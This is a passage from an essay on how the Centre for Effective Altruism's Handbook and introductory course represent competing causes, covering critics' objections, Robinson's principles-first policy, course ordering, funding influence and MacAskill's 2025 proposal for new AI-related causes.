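In the May 2022 discussion, a critic quoted this entry and argued that CEA had repeated the mistake in the third edition. The critic thought the third edition might be worse in one respect, because CEA had at least labelled the corrected second edition as its own selection but presented the third simply as effective altruism. The critic relied partly on Michael Plant, who had long urged the movement's central organisations to be more "morally inclusive". Plant recalled Gertler telling him that CEA had put together the course curriculum with little or no input from non-longtermists.

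Gertler replied that he had written to four people who worked on global development or animal welfare about the Handbook, as distinct from the curriculum. Two of them, Plant and Sella Nevo, sent useful comments, one was too busy, and one seemed interested but never sent anything. A dozen test readers also went through the text, at least three for each section. He wished he had written to more people.

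Plant said he had meant to suggest changes to the curriculum but never did, largely because he doubted that CEA would use them, whereas Gertler counted him among those who had helped with the Handbook. They may have been describing different texts or different exchanges. The critic accepted that the process had been better than it first seemed. But no test reader saw the whole book, so none could judge its overall balance. The critic suggested paying people from poverty and animal groups to assess how it presented their causes. Gertler broadly agreed, though he would have asked them what to add.

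Dalton defended the third edition's title. He thought it suited this edition better than the last because CEA was trying to represent the range of expert opinion, had asked members for input and encouraged readers to form their own views. He also promised to show the next version to critics and people who were not longtermists. CEA did so in August, when about 15 outside readers reviewed the fourth edition, including critics of earlier editions and several people who focused on global health. CEA described their feedback as generally positive but did not name them in its announcement.

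Reviewers like these can catch a poor explanation of malaria work or point out a missing argument, but the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) kept the decision about how much space malaria should get. CEA's *Moderation and Content* applies the 2022 editors' main consideration, explaining each area well, to all introductory material. After leaving the post, Dalton wrote in *CEA's Approach to Moderation and Content Curation* that he did not think any version would please everyone and was not sure he had handled the question well.

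### Robinson's case against following surveys

Zachary Robinson became CEA's chief executive in February 2024. That August, in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, Robinson (2024) rejected the suggestion that CEA should mirror the whole community's priorities as recorded in surveys. Such a policy would give equal weight to people who had thought about causes for years and people who had barely started. Members' views also change. In the 2019 EA Survey, 42% of respondents favoured a different cause from the one they favoured when they joined.

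Robinson's other reason was that following surveys would mean assuming that CEA exists only to serve the movement, whereas its main goal is to do good in the world. "I view the community as CEA's team, not its customers," he wrote.

Commenters objected that most of CEA's programmes, including conferences, support for groups and the Forum, work by serving members. One argued that much of CEA's power comes from people seeing it as the movement's representative, and that members give it this power on condition that it acts on their behalf. A former employee defended Robinson by pointing out that the organisation is called the Centre for Effective Altruism, not the Centre for Effective Altruists. Robinson later suggested setting aside the comparison with teams and customers, and said CEA wanted to listen closely to members.

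His argument gives CEA a good reason not to copy survey results into the Handbook. But in its account of the 2018 mistake, CEA named two acceptable options, changing the content or explaining what it represents. If CEA will not match the content to members' views, it has to explain whose views the content follows. Telling course participants that the readings reflect the diversity of views within effective altruism is too vague, because a newcomer could think they match the survey that Robinson declined to follow.

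Robinson was more open than earlier leaders about what else affects CEA's choice of causes, listing its staff's opinions and its funders' priorities. Most of CEA's money came from a team at Open Philanthropy concerned mainly with risks from emerging technologies. Robinson was describing CEA's work in general and gave no example of a funder influencing the Handbook.

He also had doubts about relying on experts. CEA could cite surveys from the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting, to justify more emphasis on existential risk, and then invite more people who work on existential risk to the next one. Their answers would seem to confirm the original decision. Robinson did not think CEA had to decide how much weight to give these opinions, since its staff and funders also favoured work on existential risk. But the experts, staff and funders are not independent of one another, because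 CEA recruits from a movement that it helps to shape and depends on a funder active in the same field. Between 2016 and 2019, CEA had already invited a disproportionate number of people from longtermist organisations and people working on global catastrophic risks to a meeting that it called the EA Leaders Forum.

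## Whether an introduction can teach principles without steering readers to a cause

CEA sidesteps the dispute over representation by putting less weight on causes and more on how people choose between them. Zach Robinson lists four principles that he thinks characterise effective altruism. Scope sensitivity means giving weight to numbers, so that saving a thousand lives matters a lot more than saving ten. Scout mindset means trying to find out what is true instead of defending one's own ideas. Impartiality means helping those who need it most, whether or not they are like us or near us. Recognition of tradeoffs means accepting that time and money are limited, so anyone who wants to improve the world has to set priorities. CEA uses the term "principles-first" for promoting these ideas above any single cause.

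For an introductory course, this policy assumes that a teacher can explain the principles without ranking causes, that the teacher needs real problems as examples, and that readers can treat those problems as examples rather than advice. The need for examples is the least controversial assumption and the easiest to defend. Robinson wants people to act on the principles as well as think about them, and in 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that a text without causes would be too philosophical and would misrepresent what most members do.

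### Principles and the conclusions that come with them

The principles alone do not determine which cause is best. Someone who cares about everyone equally but doubts that anybody can predictably affect the distant future might donate to malaria charities, while someone who thinks we can affect it, and that this matters most, might use the same principles to prioritize reducing existential risk.

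*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) argues that the movement's leaders have taken advantage of this breadth. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, followed the movement's online writing for four years without taking part and drew on 4,836 texts. In this account, words like "impartiality" had two meanings. The general public was told that people matter equally wherever they live, which is a reason to buy bed nets, while committed members also understood the word to mean that people matter equally whenever they live, which is a reason to protect future generations. Because both ideas go by the same word, a newcomer who has accepted the first can be led gradually to the second across what Gleiberman calls a "credibility bridge". A commenter on the Forum thought the ambiguity was inherent in effective altruism, since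 "do the most good" is so broad that deciding how to do it always requires further assumptions.

Robinson's definition of impartiality gives Gleiberman some support. His examples of neglected groups are people in low-income countries, animals and future generations, the same order in which the course introduces them. But it is disputed whether people who may never exist have the same claim on us as people alive now. Michael Plant, the critic who had commented on the third edition, defends person-affecting views, which roughly hold that an outcome can only be better if it is better for somebody. On such a view, failing to create a happy person harms no one. A reader who learns impartiality from Robinson's list could accept part of the case for longtermism without noticing that that part needs an argument.

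Another commenter had the opposite complaint, that Robinson's principles were too vague. The commenter said that recognising tradeoffs sounded like something that would happen anyway, and could not tell what the list implied about how CEA would behave. Robinson replied that the principles had real content, which other writers had explained at length. If the principles are as vague as this commenter thought, the choice of examples matters even more.

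The principles rule out some choices. *The Lessons of Effective Altruism* (Rubenstein, 2016) begins with Carol Sue Snowden, an Ohio librarian who left more than $1 million to her library and seven local schools. By the movement's standards, she was right to give but should have chosen an organisation that does more good. A course that teaches these principles cannot be neutral about Snowden's choice, even if it is neutral between malaria and AI as causes.

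A reader of the 2022 edition raised a related problem with one of its essays, "Four Ideas You Already Believe In". The reader took it to argue that people are already committed to effective altruism because it follows from four beliefs they hold. The reader objected that people also have other beliefs, such as a strong preference for one cause or a special duty to certain people, and may apply the four ideas only where those other beliefs don't override them.

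Strictly, a conclusion that follows from four beliefs still follows when a person adds a fifth, though the fifth may make their beliefs inconsistent. But the objection works if people hold the four ideas as rules with exceptions, as most probably do. Robinson's wording allows for some of these exceptions, because it applies impartiality only to "the resources we choose to devote to helping others". Parents can therefore put their own children first without breaking the principle. Snowden could not have used this defence, because the money was already meant for charity.

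### Lessons that nobody states

Rubenstein reviewed two popular books, Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, not the Handbook. She thought they had a "hidden curriculum", lessons that readers can pick up although no one states or even intends them. She found four: that effective altruists are heroic rescuers, that doing good is mostly an individual project, that it does not require listening to the people affected, and that anger is the wrong response to severe poverty.

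Rubenstein traced the first lesson to examples in which both authors compare donating to rescuing people from a burning building. Donors who want to be rescuers may prefer public health programmes, because a charity can tell each of them how many lives their money will save. Credit for a political reform is much harder to divide. She therefore thinks the examples push readers towards bed nets and away from politics, whereas Gleiberman thinks they push readers past bed nets and towards AI.

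Rubenstein said she could not offer evidence of how far members had absorbed these lessons. Her criticism still has some bearing on the Handbook, because the third edition let readers replace the opening articles with chapters of *Doing Good Better*. The Centre for Effective Altruism at least tries to counter the rescuer's attitude in its current introduction to the course. It reminds participants that they are discussing real lives and that they can do so much good only because the world is "profoundly unequal". But it also calls them lucky to be in this position, which differs from the anger at injustice that Rubenstein wanted to allow for.

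### A teaching sequence or a path to AI

The course runs from poverty and animals through existential risk and longtermism to AI, an order that makes sense for teaching. Global health has relatively clear figures showing how much charities differ. The animal chapter extends a concern for distant people to other species. The chapters on existential risk and longtermism introduce expected value and forecasting, which readers can then use to think about AI. Gertler's groups also needed more help with AI than with the earlier causes, which supports leaving it until late.

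But one would also expect this order if CEA wanted to lead people from familiar causes to the one it favours. In 2018 CEA described its outreach as a funnel with a wide audience at the top and a small, committed core at the bottom. The stages measured involvement, not opinions about causes, but Gleiberman argues that the two went together. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that new members tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often then convinced by the arguments about existential risk. An analysis of the 2017 EA Survey also suggested that poverty was the easiest cause for newcomers to relate to, and that AI became more appealing with time. The course follows a similar progression over a period of weeks.

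Plant had made a related criticism in 2017, describing a "marketing gap" between what organisations said effective altruism was about and what they thought it should be about. He asked them to be "morally inclusive", by which he meant welcoming and representing the different ways of doing good that thoughtful people had proposed. He hoped this would reduce groupthink and infighting and help the movement grow. By 2022 he thought the gap had closed a little, partly because 80,000 Hours had become much more open about its longtermism, though this openness was not the inclusiveness he had asked for.

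The charge of hiding the real priority does not fit the Handbook well. Singer and MacAskill told readers of the 2015 edition that existential risk might be the most important cause, and members attacked the 2018 edition for having too much about AI. The current contents page lists the AI chapter, so readers can see it before they start on poverty. Gleiberman's best evidence of concealment comes from outside the Handbook, such as Yudkowsky's 2015 statement that existential risk could not be the public face of effective altruism. Gleiberman also quotes members whose experiences were mixed. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was happy with the focus on the far future but felt that the difference between public material and insiders' views was a bit like "a conspiracy or a church". Another member came for the poverty charities, took several years to accept longtermism and never felt tricked.

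The suspicion that the course persuades people gradually is harder to dismiss. Gertler's participants spent their first three weeks almost entirely on near-term causes, but Gleiberman's account predicts that kind of start, so this is not evidence against it. If CEA applied each thinking tool to several causes, that would be stronger evidence against gradual persuasion. Expected value can help a donor compare cash transfers with a risky campaign for policy reform, and forecasting can help predict the spread of malaria. But CEA teaches expected value alongside existential risk and forecasting alongside longtermism, which may give the impression that its more advanced tools are meant for longtermist causes.

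The 2022 editors also reversed the order of two chapters, putting existential risk before longtermism, and did not explain the change when they announced the edition. The new order lets readers accept the case for preventing pandemics before they decide what they owe to future generations. It could also make existential risk easier to promote. Several members whom Gleiberman quotes argued in 2022 that outreach should focus on the danger and leave out longtermism, because the danger was alarming enough without controversial philosophy.

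The obvious test is whether participants change their minds about causes, and in which direction. In the 2019 EA Survey, 42% of respondents had changed cause since joining the movement. This is the best-known figure, but it combines changes in every direction and includes people who had never taken the course. Robinson sees it as a sign of open-mindedness, but a critic could see it as evidence that the movement steers people toward its preferred causes. People who lost interest because of the emphasis on AI are also less likely to answer such a survey. CEA could learn more by asking participants, including those who drop out, which causes they prefer before and after the course.

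Robinson's history fits both interpretations. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety and failed. He then took a job at Open Philanthropy because he was attracted by its search for better ways to help and its work on global health. At first he thought AI safety was a delusion of privileged people in technology. He changed his mind after many hours talking with people who shared his principles, many of them vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor. He tells this story to show that principles can persuade people who are unmoved by arguments for a single cause. But it also shows that he was drawn in partly by work on global poverty and ended up putting AI first.

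### Room for disagreement

Participants are less likely to be steered if they read good arguments against what they are being taught. In May 2022 Plant complained that three of the five cause sections in the introductory course were about longtermism, and that he could not find a critique of it, even in the week called "What might we be missing?" Gertler pointed out that the required reading for that week included "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment about letting a tiny chance of an enormous payoff decide what we do, and that the optional list had more criticism.

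Another critic replied that "Pascal's Mugging" was relevant to longtermism but not specific to it. The required texts also left out the objection this critic had found most common, that the far future is too hard to influence. Gertler agreed that it would be useful to add. He had not noticed the gap because he thought both of his groups had discussed the objection anyway. A good discussion can make up for a missing text, but not for someone who reads the Handbook alone.

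Dalton also agreed that the course should include critiques and asked members for the best ones. Plant thought there were few strong, readable critiques and was discussing a grant to write some. He suggested person-affecting views, the difficulty of knowing what our actions will do in the distant future, and the worry that longtermism might lead to totalitarianism. He didn't find this last worry very serious, but wanted longtermists to answer it. One commenter thought "Why I am probably not a longtermist" was by far the best of the texts on offer, and that two others were too technical for beginners. Another suggested text argued against focusing on extinction but in favour of other longtermist work, so it was not really a critique of longtermism.

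One participant was unsure whether an introduction should have to include criticism, especially under pressure from opponents, because this could turn the curriculum into a contest between camps. Plant was "almost stunned" by this. He thought any introduction to doing good should give the arguments for and against the main positions, and that even a course purely on longtermism would cover objections to it.

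In August 2022, CEA added criticism to every session, which largely met Plant's objection. But this criticism was optional, so people short of time could read the case for a cause and skip the replies.

After the FTX collapse, readings on naive consequentialism replaced the complaints about the movement's free spending in the seventh section. The new readings warn about a way of reasoning that people can fall into when they take the principles too far. Robinson accepts a similar worry, that effective altruism can encourage a dangerous focus on maximising. The change improved a course about principles, because readers now learn how the principles themselves can go wrong, but it does little to help them decide between causes.

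### AI's priority and CEA's funding

Robinson acknowledges that AI safety has received the most attention when CEA has had to choose between causes. He expects this to continue, though he sometimes worries that it can go too far. At the EA Global conferences in 2023, a third of the main-stage content was about issues common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% was on existential risk, 21% on global health and development and 15% on animal welfare. Longtermist causes had a similar share, 61%, of the reading time in the Handbook's cause chapters in 2022. CEA seems to have had similar priorities in both places, even though different people chose the content.

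CEA's main funder, Open Philanthropy's team for global catastrophic risks, is part of the explanation. Robinson thought it would probably be wrong to spend the team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. CEA also has to show progress on measures the funder cares about if it wants further grants. Robinson hoped to find a wider range of funders so that CEA's income would better reflect its principles. But in an informal survey in 2023, CEA's staff most often chose reducing existential risk as a key priority, so it is hard to say how much the Handbook would change under a different funder.

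Around 2018, CEA assessed its grants to local groups mainly by how many group members reached the interview stage for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas. It based its list of suitable roles on the careers that 80,000 Hours recommended, which a critic described as predominantly longtermist. Organisers assessed this way had a reason to steer newcomers, whatever the curriculum contained. Dalton said in 2022 that CEA no longer used these criteria and had been careful to keep preferences between causes out of its measures of success.

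### A proposal for more causes

In 2025 MacAskill argued that a principles-first policy could become an excuse for keeping the same causes. If the world has changed, he wrote, people who follow the principles should expect their priorities to change too. He wanted effective altruism to take on the task of ensuring a good transition to a society with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task. He suggested that "maybe 30% or more" of the curriculum should cover causes other than AI safety, biological risks, animal welfare and global health. He also wanted it to include a lot of material on the values and habits of thought that people will need in a rapidly changing world.

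His list of new causes included the character and welfare of AI systems, their political and economic rights, AI-driven persuasion, AI-assisted coups, the preservation of democracy, and the governance of space. General material takes up about 38% of the current reading time. If CEA kept that share and gave the new causes 30%, it would have to cut the existing cause chapters from 62% of the reading time to 32%, or by about half.

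Most of the new causes also concern AI, so the course would cover more causes but a narrower range of subjects. MacAskill would probably disagree, because he thinks of AI as a set of predictions that affect almost every cause. Someone who works on global development, for example, could study how the world's poorest people might benefit from the transition. This is a fair point about the world, but participants in a course based on it could hear about AI in almost every session.

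The replies were mostly friendly, with some reservations. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy worried that readers would wrongly conclude that effective altruism should be all about AGI, and MacAskill strongly agreed. One commenter thought the new fields had so few mentors and so little feedback that newcomers could easily achieve nothing or do harm. The same commenter thought that members of the movement tend to overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. Another feared that an influx of people who think mainly in terms of individuals and consequences would distort fields that need other approaches. These are stronger objections to sending beginners into the new fields than to telling them that the fields exist.

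MacAskill also had the impression that people who handle communications for effective altruism wanted to play down its focus on AI. CEA's 2025 strategy made growth and a better public image two of its main aims. He thought improving the movement's culture was now more urgent, and that worrying about the brand had done harm. If he was right, a version of Plant's marketing gap still existed eight years later. In May 2026 the Handbook still had its five cause chapters, from poverty to AI.
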